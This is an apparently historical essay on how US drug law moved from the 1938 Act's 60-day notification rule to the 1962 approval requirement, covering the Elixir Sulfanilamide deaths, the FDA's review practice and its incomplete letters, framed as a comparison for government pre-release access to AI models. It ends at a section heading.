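# From notification to approval in US drug law, 1938 to 1962, and what it implies for government access to AI models

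## US drug law before 1938 and the sulfanilamide deaths

Between 1938 and 1962 the United States reversed its rule for putting a new medicine on sale. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a maker could start selling a drug 60 days after filing an application unless the government postponed or refused it. The Drug Amendments of 1962 required the maker to wait until the government approved the application. How this change happened bears on whether rules that give governments early access to artificial intelligence (AI) models can later become powers to delay or refuse their release.

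### The Food and Drugs Act of 1906

Before 1938 the main federal law on medicines was the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, better known as the Pure Food and Drugs Act, which banned adulterated and misbranded goods from interstate commerce. The Act defined both terms narrowly. According to Lehnhard (1973), in *A Legislative History of the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, a drug was adulterated if it carried a name listed in the United States Pharmacopoeia or the National Formulary, the official reference books of standard preparations, but did not meet the standard printed there. A maker could avoid this by stating a different standard on the bottle and meeting it. A drug was misbranded if its label misdescribed the contents, if it imitated another product, or if the label left out the quantity of alcohol, narcotics or certain other listed substances. The label could omit most other ingredients.

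Officials enforced the Act after goods had gone on sale. The Department of Agriculture's Bureau of Chemistry, which later became the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), examined samples. When it found a violation, the government could prosecute the seller or seize the goods through a court. If the owner contested the seizure, the government had to prove its case. Harvey Washington Wiley, the chemist who did most to bring about the Act, had expected milder enforcement. According to Junod (2018), in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, he thought his chemists would explain each violation to the offender, who would then start producing pure products.

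Claims about what a drug could cure were especially hard to police. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the labelling rules covered a drug's identity but not its curative powers. Congress responded in 1912 with the Sherley Amendment, which outlawed therapeutic claims that were both false and fraudulent. To show fraud, the government had to prove that the seller intended to deceive. David Cavers, one of the lawyers who drafted the first bill to replace the old Act, describes two cases in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. The government spent ten years and $75,000 getting the tuberculosis claims off the label of a product that had started out as a horse liniment and ended up as a supposed cure for almost every human ill. The producer of Banbar, a horsetail-weed extract, stood trial under the Sherley Amendment and was acquitted, though Cavers thought the product as deadly as poison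 to a diabetic who took it in place of insulin.

A worse gap was that the Act did not prohibit drugs that did direct physical harm. Cavers points out that the FDA could not stop the distribution of even a lethal drug if it met its own declared strength and carried no false label. A maker did not have to show a drug to any official before selling it, and there was no requirement to test it, "none whatsoever", as FDA historian John Swann says in the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*.

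Vaccines, sera and antitoxins were the only class of drugs that needed a federal licence before sale. In the autumn of 1901, thirteen children in St. Louis died of tetanus from a diphtheria antitoxin that the city's Board of Health had prepared from an infected horse, and nine more died of tetanus after vaccination in Camden, New Jersey. According to the FDA, Congress then passed the Biologics Control Act of 1902 quickly and without notable opposition. The Act required makers of these products to hold an annual licence. The Public Health Service, which ran the scheme, could not deny a licence on the ground that a product did not work. Coleman (2017) finds that the Service therefore generally read the Act narrowly, to limit the number of worthless drugs that carried a government licence. The licensing scheme was thirty years old when work began on a new drug bill.

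### Elixir Sulfanilamide

In the 1930s, sulfanilamide was a valuable new treatment for streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely for some time as tablets and powder. In June 1937, a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the southern states wanted it as a liquid. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how Harold Cole Watkins, the firm's chief chemist, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical more commonly used in antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. In early September it began sending the mixture across the country, in 633 shipments.

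A few animal experiments would have shown that the solvent was deadly, as would a search of the medical journals, which had already reported kidney damage. The victims, many of them children with sore throats, were ill for one to three weeks as their kidneys failed. On 11 October, doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported deaths to the American Medical Association. Its laboratory identified the solvent as the poison, and the association issued warnings through newspapers and radio. The FDA learned of the deaths on 14 October from a physician in New York. The law had not required the company to tell the agency that the product existed.

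Massengill had by then sent telegrams to more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors asking for the product back, but without mentioning that it was lethal. It sent a sterner message only when the FDA insisted. Nearly all of the agency's field force, 239 inspectors and chemists, searched for the bottles. They questioned the firm's 200 salesmen and checked thousands of order slips. With help from state and local officials, they recovered 234 gallons and one pint of the 240 gallons that the company had made and distributed, and the remaining six gallons or so caused the deaths.

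Sources differ on the number of deaths. Cavers, writing within months of the new Act, gave at least 73 and perhaps over 90, while Lehnhard gives 107. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* and the American Institute of the History of Pharmacy (AIHP) both give 105, which The Scientist divides into 71 adults and 34 children.

The FDA had a weak legal basis for recovering the drug. It made 25 seizures, all for misbranding, because the word "elixir" implied a solution in alcohol and this one contained none. Had Massengill sold the same liquid as a "solution", Ballentine writes, the agency would have had no authority to recover it. Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, complained of having to proceed on "a technical and trivial charge of misbranding" and called for a law requiring every medicine on the market to be safe when used as directed. Other drugs supported his case, including dinitrophenol,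 which was still blinding and killing people years after it went on sale. The firm's owner, Samuel Massengill, denied any responsibility for the deaths, and no federal law had required him to test the drug for safety.

### How the new-drug clause entered the bill

A bill to replace the 1906 Act had already been before Congress for more than four years. Rexford Tugwell, Assistant Secretary of Agriculture in the new Roosevelt administration, started the work in 1933 after Campbell confirmed to him that the old law was as weak as its critics claimed. A small group of officials and outside lawyers began drafting in late March. Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician and former city health commissioner, introduced their text on 12 June, though he later admitted he had not read it in full.

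The 1933 bill left out licensing, the obvious stronger instrument. Cavers thought that licensing by an administration with broad powers to make rules and decide cases would "greatly augment consumer protection" if it were feasible. But his group's task was to revise the law within the existing administrative framework, and the trouble that even their milder bill ran into convinced him that Congress would never have accepted a stronger one. He also doubted that anyone yet knew how to solve the scientific and administrative problems of licensing all drugs. The bill instead classed a drug as adulterated if it was or might be dangerous to health under the conditions of use on its label. This would have let the FDA seize a drug because it was poisonous, but only after it had gone on sale.

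Industry fought the bill hard, and drug makers warned that it would end the American people's right to "self-medication". According to Cavers, the three issues that dominated the struggle from 1935 on were how many seizures of one product the FDA could bring at once, whether the FDA or the Federal Trade Commission should police advertising, and how far courts could overturn the Secretary of Agriculture's regulations. Apple growers, who feared limits on insecticide residues, were formidable on the last issue. Cavers does not include review of drugs before sale among these main issues.

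Cavers calls the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths "directly responsible" for the new-drug provision, but he concedes that the disaster could quite possibly have happened even if Congress had already passed one of the earlier bills. Such a bill would have given the FDA a better ground for its seizures but no better chance of preventing the first deaths. In November 1937 both houses of Congress asked the Secretary of Agriculture for an account of the affair, which he gave in *Elixir Sulfanilamide—Massengill* (1938).

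In the short session that autumn, Copeland introduced a separate bill, S. 3073. It would have barred from interstate commerce any drug "not generally recognized as safe for use" unless its packer held a notice that the Secretary had found the drug not unsafe. Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky introduced a similar but fuller bill in the House. The Senate passed Copeland's bill without debate on 5 May 1938, but Chapman's became law. A House committee put it, with minor changes, into the general food and drug bill, which President Roosevelt signed on 25 June 1938.

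Copeland's version barred sale without a government finding of safety. The enacted clause reversed that default, so an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the Secretary intervened. Cavers describes both versions without commenting on the reversal, and nothing in his account suggests that anyone fought over it. If the Senate passed S. 3073 in the form he quotes, it voted to require a finding of safety 24 years before Congress enacted such a rule.

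The 1938 Act is a standard example of a law passed in response to a disaster. Carpenter and Sin (2007) use it as their case in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, and they report that scholars commonly believe new regulatory statutes follow tragedies or scandals, when public outcry pushes politicians to act. That account only partly fits the Act as a whole. The Senate had passed versions of the bill in 1935 and March 1937, and the House had passed one in 1936, although Lehnhard writes that Congress took no action toward a new law until the elixir deaths. Cavers saw little reason at any point to doubt that some law would pass. He also complains that the press ignored the bill. The *New York Times* seems to have put it on the front page only once in five years, because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. The new-drug clause fits the account much better, since it was added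 only after the deaths and in direct response to them.

### Four kinds of premarket rule

Copeland's bill and the enacted clause both made safety the standard, but they differed in what happened if officials did nothing. Premarket rules, which set what must happen before a product goes on sale, also differ in whether the government has a refusal power (the legal power to stop the sale on stated grounds). They differ too in whether the government judges safety alone or also efficacy (whether the product has the effect its maker claims). The comparison with AI requires distinguishing four arrangements.

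| Arrangement | What the maker does before sale | If the government objects | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access without a refusal power | Lets officials examine or test the product | Officials can advise or warn, but the maker may still sell | The maker may sell |
| Notification with a refusal power | Tells the government about the product, with any evidence the law requires, and waits a set time | The government can stop the sale on grounds set out in law | The maker may sell once the time has run out |
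| Approval for safety | Submits evidence that the product is safe | The maker may not sell | The maker may not sell |
| Approval for safety and efficacy | Submits evidence that the product is safe and that it works | The maker may not sell | The maker may not sell |

The table omits the 1906 Act because that law gave officials no contact with a drug before sale. The 1938 Act is classed as notification with a refusal power, although writers often use stronger terms for it, such as Lehnhard's "pre-market clearance". Copeland's S. 3073 would have required approval for safety, and the 1902 licence for vaccines and antitoxins came close to that. The 1962 law required approval for safety and efficacy, and the statute's wording changed too. Under the 1938 Act an application became "effective", whereas *Public Law 87-781* (1962), the text of the Drug Amendments, refers to "approval of an application".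 None of these drug laws gave the government access alone. That arrangement is found in AI, where a law or an agreement may let a government body test a model before its release without the power to hold it back.

A writer in The Spectator (1962) observed in August, while the Drug Amendments were still before Congress, that many European and Latin American countries already required a licence before a new drug went on sale, and that their authorities judged whether it was effective as well as safe. The writer thought people in the United States had come to associate the word "licence" with state control and socialism.

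## What the 1938 Act required before a new drug could be sold

The clause that Congress added after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths became section 505 of the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938). Subsection (a) forbade anyone to ship a new drug in interstate commerce unless an application for it was "effective". The other subsections set out how an application became effective, how the government could prevent that, and what it could do afterwards. Most of the Act came into force a year after Roosevelt signed it, but section 505 applied immediately.

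Congress gave these powers to the Secretary of Agriculture, whose department then included the FDA. They later passed to the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare. Daniel Friedman, arguing for the government in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott and Dunning, Inc.* (1973), told the Supreme Court that the Secretary had delegated virtually all of them to the FDA.

Anyone who shipped a new drug without an effective application faced up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. For a second conviction, or where the person meant to defraud or mislead, the maximum rose to three years and $10,000. The government could also ask a court to forbid further shipments or condemn the goods. The FDA could not impose these penalties or orders itself. A federal appeals court explained in *Bentex Pharmaceuticals Inc v. Richardson* that the agency handled clearance, but only the district courts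 could grant the remedies that enforced it. A court had to order the destruction of an unlawfully shipped new drug, although it could let the owner of other condemned goods bring them into compliance. Under these rules, the FDA could have seized Elixir Sulfanilamide because Massengill had filed no application, regardless of the drug's name.

### Which drugs counted as new

Section 201(p) defined a "new drug" mainly by what experts thought of it. A drug was new if qualified experts did not generally recognise a drug of its composition as safe under the conditions of use on its labelling. It was also new if safety investigations had led experts to recognise it as safe but it had not yet been used "to a material extent or for a material time" outside those investigations. To leave the category, a drug therefore needed a record of ordinary use as well as good test results.

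Because the definition depended on a drug's composition, an unfamiliar mixture could be a new drug even if it contained a familiar ingredient. Sulfanilamide tablets had a record of safe use by 1937, but sulfanilamide dissolved in diethylene glycol had none.

Congress exempted older drugs. A drug that had been subject to the 1906 Act before June 1938 was not "new" merely because experts did not generally recognise it as safe, as long as its labelling made the same claims about the conditions of its use. Lehnhard notes that the FDA could remove such drugs from the market only if it could prove them dangerous. A maker who relabelled an old drug for a larger dose or a different illness lost the exemption and needed an effective application unless experts generally recognised the new use as safe.

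A drug could also stop being new. Friedman wrote that usually one or two applications for a drug took effect, doctors used it for two or three years without trouble, and other firms then brought out the same drug or a close variant without applying, on the ground that experts now recognised it as safe. The trade called these "me-too" drugs. He estimated that there were probably 30,000 to 50,000 me-too prescription drugs in 1962, compared with about 4,000 applications covering drugs then on sale. If those estimates are roughly right, most prescription drugs on the market had never gone through section 505 themselves. The section also did not require a firm to ask the FDA whether its product was new. A firm could decide for itself that the product was not new and start selling it, at the risk that a court would later disagree.

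### The application and the sixty days

Under subsection (b), the maker had to submit six things in its new drug application (NDA):

1. complete reports of any investigations into "whether or not" the drug was safe;
2. a list of everything used as a component of the drug;
3. a full statement of its composition;
4. a full description of the methods, facilities and controls used to make, process and pack it;
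5. samples of the drug and its components, if the FDA required them;
6. specimens of the proposed labelling.

The words "whether or not" mean that the maker had to give the FDA its unfavourable results as well as its favourable ones. Subsection (b) did not specify any test, on animals or on people. The standard for testing, "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable", appeared among the grounds for refusal. Since the file would contain manufacturing secrets, another section of the Act made it a crime for anyone to reveal them outside the department and the courts or to use them for personal advantage.

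Under subsection (c), the application took effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless the FDA notified the applicant in writing before then that it was postponing the date. The agency could postpone for as long as it needed to study the application, up to 180 days after filing.

Suppose a maker files an application on 1 March. If the FDA does nothing, the application takes effect on 30 April and the maker may start shipping. The FDA can postpone that date to 28 August at the latest, if it sends notice by 29 April. To keep the drug off the market beyond 28 August, it must issue an order of refusal by 27 August, because the Act required the order to come before the effective date. Otherwise the application takes effect on 28 August, even if officials are still studying it. The agency later got around this timetable with the incomplete letter, which told an applicant that its application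 lacked required material and so kept the 60 days from running out.

Postponing took much less work than refusing. The FDA could postpone with one letter and did not have to state any fault in the drug. Before refusing, it had to give the applicant notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and then make findings. That was a lot to do in 60 days, so if the FDA had doubts about a drug, it had good reason to postpone first.

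### Refusal and appeal

Subsection (d) gave four grounds for refusal:

- The investigations did not include adequate tests of the drug's safety under the conditions on its proposed labelling.
- The results showed that the drug was unsafe under those conditions, or did not show that it was safe.
- The manufacturing methods, facilities or controls were inadequate to preserve the drug's identity, strength, quality and purity.
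- The FDA had too little information to determine whether the drug was safe.

In judging whether it had enough information, the FDA could use anything it knew about the drug, even if it wasn't in the application. If it found that any of the grounds for refusal applied, it had to refuse the application, because the Act used the word "shall". But section 505 did not require a finding on every application, and one that officials never opened took effect after the same waiting period as one they had reviewed and found acceptable.

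Under subsection (h), an applicant had 60 days to challenge a refusal in a federal district court. The court had to accept the FDA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them. This was the ordinary rule for court review of federal agencies, and the apple growers had campaigned to keep it out of the sections on food and drug regulations. (The 1962 law used "substantial evidence" differently, for the proof that a drug works.) The court could send the case back for the FDA to hear new evidence if the applicant had good reason for not producing it earlier. The refusal stayed in force during the appeal unless the court specifically ordered otherwise. In the example, a maker whose application was refused on 20 August would have until 19 October to go to court and could not ship in the meantime.

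Only the applicant had this right of appeal. Section 505 gave doctors, patients and rival firms no way to contest an application that had taken effect. Subsection (f) required the FDA to reverse its own refusal whenever the facts justified it.

Friedman told the Court that makers rarely tried to sell a drug once the FDA had decided it could not let the application take effect. He attributed this to the nature of drugs and to public concern about them. The FDA's decision was usually enough to keep a drug off the market, and criminal penalties were available if a maker sold it anyway.

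### How the burden of proof moved at the deadline

The maker had to supply evidence that a new drug was safe. The FDA could refuse an application without showing that the drug would hurt anyone. It could refuse because the tests were too few, because they did not settle whether the drug was safe, or because it had too little information to decide. But if the FDA found the evidence inadequate, it had to act before the application took effect.

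Once the application took effect, uncertainty about the drug's safety counted in the maker's favour. Under subsection (e) the FDA had to suspend an application, again after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, if it found that the drug was unsafe or that the application contained an untrue statement of a material fact. A finding that the drug was unsafe had to be based on clinical experience, new methods of testing, or methods that had not seemed reasonably applicable when the application took effect.

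| What the FDA finds | Before the application takes effect | After it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the drug is unsafe | Must refuse | Must suspend, if the evidence is of a kind listed in subsection (e) |
| Tests that do not settle whether the drug is safe | Must refuse | No ground for suspension |
| Missing tests, or too little information to judge | Must refuse | No ground for suspension |
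| Inadequate manufacturing controls | Must refuse | No ground for suspension |
| An untrue statement of a material fact in the application | Not a separate ground, though it could undermine the evidence of safety | Must suspend |

Suppose that an FDA pharmacologist first opens the file from the example on 2 May, two days after the application took effect, and finds that the maker gave the drug to only a few rats for a week. In April the FDA could have postponed the application and then refused it because of such weak testing. By May it could no longer act on that ground under section 505, which now required evidence of harm. Read literally, subsection (e) even excluded some evidence of harm, such as animal deaths in a later FDA test that used a standard method everyone had thought applicable at the time of filing. The subsection may not have been read so strictly in practice.

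Section 505 also had no emergency suspension, so a drug could stay on sale until the FDA had given notice, offered a hearing and issued its order. The current *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, as reproduced by the Social Security Administration, is stricter on both withdrawal and suspension. The government can now withdraw approval when new evidence, taken together with the old, means that a drug is "not shown to be safe", and it can suspend approval at once if there is an imminent hazard to public health.

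The FDA had other powers over a drug already on sale, because the 1938 Act treated any drug as misbranded if it was dangerous to health when used as labelled. The agency could have such a drug seized, and in several places at once if it had probable cause to think the drug dangerous. It could also warn the public of an imminent danger. But if the owner contested a seizure, the government had to prove the danger in court, and either side could demand a jury. The courts also dealt with manufacturing faults that made a drug impure or weaker than its label claimed.

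### Whether "notification" is the right word

The FDA's *Part II*, a page of the agency's official history, calls the 1938 rule "pre-market approval" and says a maker had to prove to the FDA that a drug was safe before selling it. Friedman described an agency "at the gateway" and applications that the Secretary "permitted to become effective".

The statute gives some support for this. Subsection (a) is worded as a ban with an exception, and Congress called the maker's document an application rather than a notice. The application had to include the evidence on safety, not just report that the product existed, and the FDA had to refuse it if it found that evidence inadequate. When officials read an application in time and objected to it, the maker was in much the same position as under an approval rule.

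The descriptions are wrong about what happened when officials did not object, because no subsection made sale depend on a finding that the drug was safe. Copeland's separate bill would have required such a finding. Cavers, summarising section 505 within months of its passage, wrote that an application became effective in 60 days unless the Secretary refused it by order. The U.S. Supreme Court (1973) read the Act the same way in *USV Pharmaceutical v. Weinberger*, contrasting the "affirmative approval" that the 1962 law required with the earlier rule, under which an application "would automatically become effective unless a contrary order were issued". The 1938 Act also forbade makers to mention in labelling or advertising that an application was effective, which fits this reading because the claim would have been misleading if nobody at the FDA had examined the drug.

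The 1938 procedure was therefore a demanding form of notification, with a refusal power. The default mattered most when the agency ran out of time, or when officials were uneasy about a drug but could not establish one of the four grounds for refusal. The procedure also clearly gave the agency more than access alone, because subsection (d) let officials stop a sale rather than just advise against it.

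### What the Act left out

Neither the definition of a new drug nor the grounds for refusal mentioned effectiveness. Section 505 therefore gave the FDA no grounds to keep a safe, well-made drug off the market because it didn't work. In 1962 Congress inserted "and effectiveness" after "safety" in the definition, which confirms that the earlier wording did not cover effectiveness. According to Lehnhard, the FDA did consider effectiveness when it judged safety, but a maker never had to prove that its product did what it was reputed to do.

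The Act used its labelling rules to deal with false claims of benefit after a drug went on sale. A drug was misbranded if its labelling was "false or misleading in any particular", and the government no longer had to prove intent to deceive, as the Sherley Amendment had required. Under the stricter 1933 bill, if a label named a disease that the drug could only relieve, the maker would have had to print beside the name, in letters of the same size, that the drug was not a cure. The trade objected that few drugs cured anything and that buyers would take the statement to mean the product was worthless. The requirement had disappeared by 1935. Cavers warned that consumers would still be misled on a serious scale unless courts treated silence about a drug's limits as misbranding.

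Congress soon imposed a stricter rule on a few medicines. In December 1941 it required the FDA to test and certify every batch of insulin before sale, and in 1945 it did the same for penicillin, which the FDA had been testing for the armed forces since 1943. Streptomycin followed in 1947 and several other antibiotics in 1949. Lehnhard writes that the insulin tests were meant to assure "safe and efficacious use". Congress had therefore begun requiring an official decision before some drugs could be sold two decades before it required one for all new drugs.

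The Act also left human trials almost entirely to makers and doctors. Subsection (i), the investigational exemption, required the Secretary to write regulations exempting drugs "intended solely for investigational use" by experts qualified to investigate safety. It did not require makers to test a drug on animals before giving it to people, tell the FDA that a trial was under way, or limit the number of patients. Nor did it require doctors to tell patients that a drug was experimental. The Secretary could add conditions by regulation, but Congress specified only the purpose of the shipment and the recipients' qualifications.

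Section 505 did not require anyone, including drug makers and doctors, to report harm after a drug went on sale, although the FDA could suspend an application based on "clinical experience". FDA inspectors could enter a factory with the owner's permission and examine equipment, materials, containers and labelling, but the Act's list of what they could inspect did not include complaint files or letters from doctors. The agency therefore relied on voluntary reports of harm, as it had in 1937.

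## How the FDA applied the 1938 procedure, 1938 to 1960

The FDA's New Drug Branch received and reviewed applications. Its chief, Ralph Smith, described the work in *Assuring the Safety of New Drugs* (1956). If the branch was satisfied that a drug would be safe when used as proposed, he wrote, it allowed the application to become effective, "which means that permission is granted" for sale. Under Section 505, a drug could be sold as long as the government had not objected by the deadline. But Smith's staff worked as if the law required permission, and tried to reach a decision on every application before the sixty days ran out.

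### Three reviews and a reminder

The fullest inside account comes from Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who joined the FDA as a medical officer in August 1960. The agency's history office compiled her *Autobiographical Reflections* from interviews and talks she gave between 1974 and 1993. She says that an application had three parts, each with its own reviewer.

A chemist read the first part, which covered the drug's ingredients, how the firm made it, how it kept each batch pure and uniform, and how long the product stayed stable. A pharmacologist read the animal studies. In the basic test, the firm gave single doses of different sizes to groups of rats, mice or dogs and worked out the dose that killed half of them, known as the LD50. Testers used the midpoint because a few animals survive almost any dose and a few die from very little. Longer studies included at least one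 dose high enough to cause harm, to show what kind of damage the drug could do. Liver trouble at a high dose did not rule a drug out, but doctors then knew to watch for it in patients. The medical officer read the third part, the case reports from doctors who had tried the drug on people.

The Act required "adequate tests" without specifying any, so officials and companies had to decide together what was adequate. Smith wrote that the tests needed depended on how patients would use the drug. A drug for arthritis or epilepsy needed long animal studies because patients would take it for years, while a general anaesthetic for a single use needed only short ones. Makers of ointments had to check for irritation and sensitisation. He thought firms were investigating new drugs more thoroughly than ever. Kelsey, who arrived four years later, was "quite shocked sometimes at the caliber of the work"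 in the clinical reports. Both may have been right, since Smith was comparing applications with earlier ones and Kelsey was judging them by scientific standards.

Any one reviewer could hold up an application by objecting, but the reviewers did not work closely together. The pharmacologists belonged to a different bureau in a different building, and Kelsey recalled that the three reviewers "were not much of a team". Daniel Carpenter, whose *Reputation and Power* (2010) is a major history of the agency, puts more weight on teamwork. Warsh notes in *Frances Oldham Kelsey, Thalidomide and the Quest for Good Science* (2018) that Carpenter stresses Kelsey's place in a group that applied new professional standards.

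On the fifty-ninth day after an application arrived, the reviewers got a reminder to check that a letter had gone to the firm if they had concerns about the drug. According to Kelsey, there was always a fear that someone would be "asleep at the switch" and the drug would go on sale by default. She understood that this had happened once, but she did not name the drug or the year. If she was right, one forgotten application in more than twenty years is a good record, but it does not measure how often reviewers who were short of time read an application too quickly and let it through.

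### The incomplete letter

Reviewers who found a problem could send the firm an incomplete letter. Section 505 did not mention such letters; the FDA created them by regulation. Judge Fairchild explained how they worked in *Durovic v. Richardson* (1973), a federal appeals case. Under the rule in force in 1954, the agency did not accept an application for filing if it was "incomplete on its face" because required material was missing. The sixty days ran from filing, so the agency had no deadline for an application it had not accepted. If the firm then sent everything that was missing, the agency counted the application as filed on the day the new material arrived.

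The case concerned Krebiozen, which its promoters offered as a treatment for cancer. Marko Durovic submitted an application on 15 April 1954. On 25 May, forty days later, the government replied that it was incomplete in two respects and could not be filed. Nothing in the court record showed that he supplied the missing information or went to court. Stevan Durovic submitted another application on 27 March 1961 and added material on 31 March and 13 April. The FDA treated 13 April as the date of receipt. It wrote on 23 May that a preliminary review had found gaps, and on 9 June it sent an eight-page letter listing them. It sent that letter 57 days after 13 April, but 74 days after the 27 March submission.

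The Durovics later argued that both applications had taken effect automatically, because the government had never held a hearing or issued a refusal. The court rejected this argument, as it considered the regulation a reasonable way to determine when a firm had filed an application and to keep incomplete ones from taking effect just because time had passed.

A letter calling an application incomplete was much easier to issue than a refusal. The FDA did not have to offer a hearing or make formal findings, and the 180-day limit on postponement did not apply. The agency could also send another letter if the firm's next submission was still inadequate, as it did with thalidomide.

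By 1961 the regulation let an applicant who disputed a finding of incompleteness ask the FDA to file the application "over protest", which started the sixty days. The agency then had to offer a hearing and refuse the application in time, or let it take effect. Nobody claimed that Stevan Durovic had asked for this. Other firms probably had good reason not to ask either, since a formal refusal would have hurt a product more than a request for more data, and most of them expected to submit more drugs to the same reviewers.

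The regulation suited applications with something missing, but was less obviously suited to those that contained every required item and rested on poor studies, because inadequate testing was a ground for refusal and entitled the applicant to a hearing. Reviewers used the letter in both situations. Fairchild described the June 1961 letter as listing areas in which the Krebiozen application was "incomplete and inadequate", and Kelsey objected to the thalidomide application largely because its clinical reports were weak. The court did not discuss the difference, and its approval came more than ten years after Congress had abolished automatic effectiveness, too late to guide the officials who had relied on the letter.

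Custom also restrained the reviewers. Kelsey says that they had to specify what was wrong with an application, and that it "really was not sporting" to set one aside and then send a letter calling it incomplete when the time was up. The chemists taught the medical officers how to draft these letters and which sections of the law to cite, and the medical officers signed them.

### Applications and reviewers

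Most applications took effect. Smith gave totals for human and veterinary drugs from 1938 to 31 January 1956:

| Outcome | Applications | Share of the 10,350 submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Took effect | 7,365 | 71% |
| Incomplete | about 1,800 | 17% |
| Not a new drug, so no application needed | about 600 | 6% |
| Withdrawn by the applicant | about 500 | 5% |
| Still pending | 100 | 1% |

Smith did not list formal refusals, but there cannot have been many unless he counted them under another heading, because his other categories account for all of the roughly 3,000 applications that had not taken effect. He wrote that firms usually withdrew an application after the FDA objected that they had not adequately shown the drug to be safe. The agency therefore stopped drugs mainly through letters and objections, and hardly ever through the hearings and orders that Congress had provided.

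Yearly figures in the FDA's *Summary of NDA Approvals & Receipts, 1938 to the present* show an early rush of applications. The agency received 2,752 by the middle of 1940 and another 1,376 the next year, but only 289 in the wartime year that ended in June 1943. The number rose to 606 in 1955, then fell to 368 in 1960. Between 1950 and 1960 the FDA received 4,572 applications and 3,113 took effect, about two for every three received. This ratio is approximate because some applications took effect in a later year than they arrived, and the 1953 figures include animal drugs. The FDA's *Part III*, another page of its official history, gives a total of 13,000 by 1962.

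Few of these applications were for new substances. The FDA table lists about 220 drugs from 1950 to 1960 with an active ingredient never marketed before, equal to about 7 per cent of the applications that took effect. Smith explained that several firms might apply for the same drug, and that one firm might file separate applications for tablets, injections, and combinations with older drugs. Reviewers of such applications could draw on what they already knew about the ingredients.

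Kelsey thought that "about twelve or thirteen medical officers" were reviewing applications when she arrived at the FDA, and that a number of them worked half-time. The government paid doctors much less than they could earn elsewhere, and many doctors disliked desk work. The FDA relied on young physicians who were starting practices in Washington and could spare half a day, and it regularly lost staff to drug companies.

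With 368 applications in 1960, each medical officer would have had about 30 new ones a year, and full-time officers would have had more if part-time staff took a smaller share. Kelsey did not feel swamped at first. Applications were also much shorter than they later became. She remembered the thalidomide application as four volumes, each about the size of a city telephone directory, compared with 150 to 200 volumes or more in later decades.

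Besides new applications, the branch handled supplements, which a firm had to file if it wanted to change its manufacturing process, formula or labelling. The branch processed these in the same way as original applications. Smith counted more than 4,500 supplements and related pieces of correspondence a year. From the 1940s to the 1960s, according to the FDA's official history, the abuse of amphetamines and barbiturates required more of the agency's regulatory effort than all other drug problems combined.

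### Whether the FDA judged efficacy before 1962

Historians associate Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* with the claim that the FDA was judging efficacy before Congress told it to in 1962. There are two ways a safety law could lead officials to ask whether a drug worked.

One concerns drugs that are dangerous in themselves. "Safety is a relative term," Smith wrote. A drug for a minor complaint, or for a disease that safer drugs could treat, needed a wide margin between the dose that worked and the dose that harmed. The branch would let an application for a known dangerous drug take effect only if the drug could save or prolong life and no safer effective remedy existed. A drug that kills one patient in a hundred would be unsafe for headaches, but it might be safe enough for a cancer that kills nearly everyone who has it, if the drug does some good. An official cannot make this comparison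 without judging how well the drug works.

The other concerns drugs that are harmless but useless. If someone with a potentially fatal disease gives up conventional treatment for a drug that does nothing, the result can be irreversible. Cavers had made much the same point about Banbar and diabetics in the 1930s. Justice Marshall made it in *United States v. Rutherford* (1979), in which the Supreme Court held that the drug law made no exception for terminally ill patients who wanted Laetrile, a supposed cancer remedy. Marshall wrote that even before 1962 the FDA had considered effectiveness when it reviewed the safety of drugs for terminal illness. In a July 1962 report, which Fairchild quotes, a Senate committee also said that the agency required "a showing as to the drug's effectiveness" if a firm offered a new drug for a life-threatening disease.

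Reviewers had information about efficacy for other drugs as well. Smith expected case reports to include "the therapeutic results" along with the side effects. Kelsey's first complaint about thalidomide, a sleeping pill, was that its clinical studies did not support the firm's claims for it.

Krebiozen is the best-documented case, but it is weaker evidence than it appears, because the government turned away the 1954 and 1961 applications as incomplete and the court did not say that lack of efficacy was the reason. Efficacy came up on a separate issue, whether experts had generally recognised Krebiozen as safe before the 1962 law took effect. The government argued that a cancer drug could not be "safe" in this sense unless experts also recognised it as effective. Fairchild conceded that the opposite reading was plausible, given that Congress had added the word "effective" in 1962, but he accepted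 the government's reading, giving weight to the agency's interpretation and the Senate report. He also gave an alternative ground that did not depend on efficacy. Experts did not know what Krebiozen was made of before 1963, so they could not have recognised it even as non-toxic.

Smith described current practice in 1956, but he was writing about dangerous drugs. The statements about harmless but ineffective drugs date from 1962 or later, and by 1973 the government was trying to win a case by showing that its policy was old. These statements are still credible, because the Senate committee was describing what the FDA was doing at the time, but they do not establish when the practice began or how many drugs it kept off the market.

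The law also limited reviewers, since lack of efficacy was not in itself a ground for refusal. If a drug was harmless and meant for a minor complaint, a reviewer had no safety argument against it, however doubtful the firm's claims. An incomplete letter might have delayed such a drug, but if the firm had insisted on filing over protest, the FDA would have needed another ground to refuse it. Some people objected to efficacy review even for fatal diseases. Fairchild mentions the argument that a sufferer who hopes a harmless substance will bring relief is entitled to have it.

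Many drugs of doubtful value got through. According to Justice Douglas in *USV Pharmaceutical Corp. v. Weinberger*, applications for seven products containing citrus bioflavonoid, an extract of fruit skins, took effect in the 1950s. The U.S. Supreme Court recorded that, after 1962, an expert panel examined this firm's products and many similar ones and found no proof that they were effective for any medical use. The FDA eventually judged about a third of the new drugs from 1938 to 1962 to be ineffective, though by a stricter standard than makers had faced when they applied.

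The FDA's historian John Swann says in the FDA anniversary interview that the agency decided "in selected cases" that a drug could not be safe without being effective. The evidence supports this for drugs that carried serious risks and drugs for deadly diseases, but it does not support the claim that the FDA was judging the efficacy of new drugs in general.

### Certified drugs and prescription drugs

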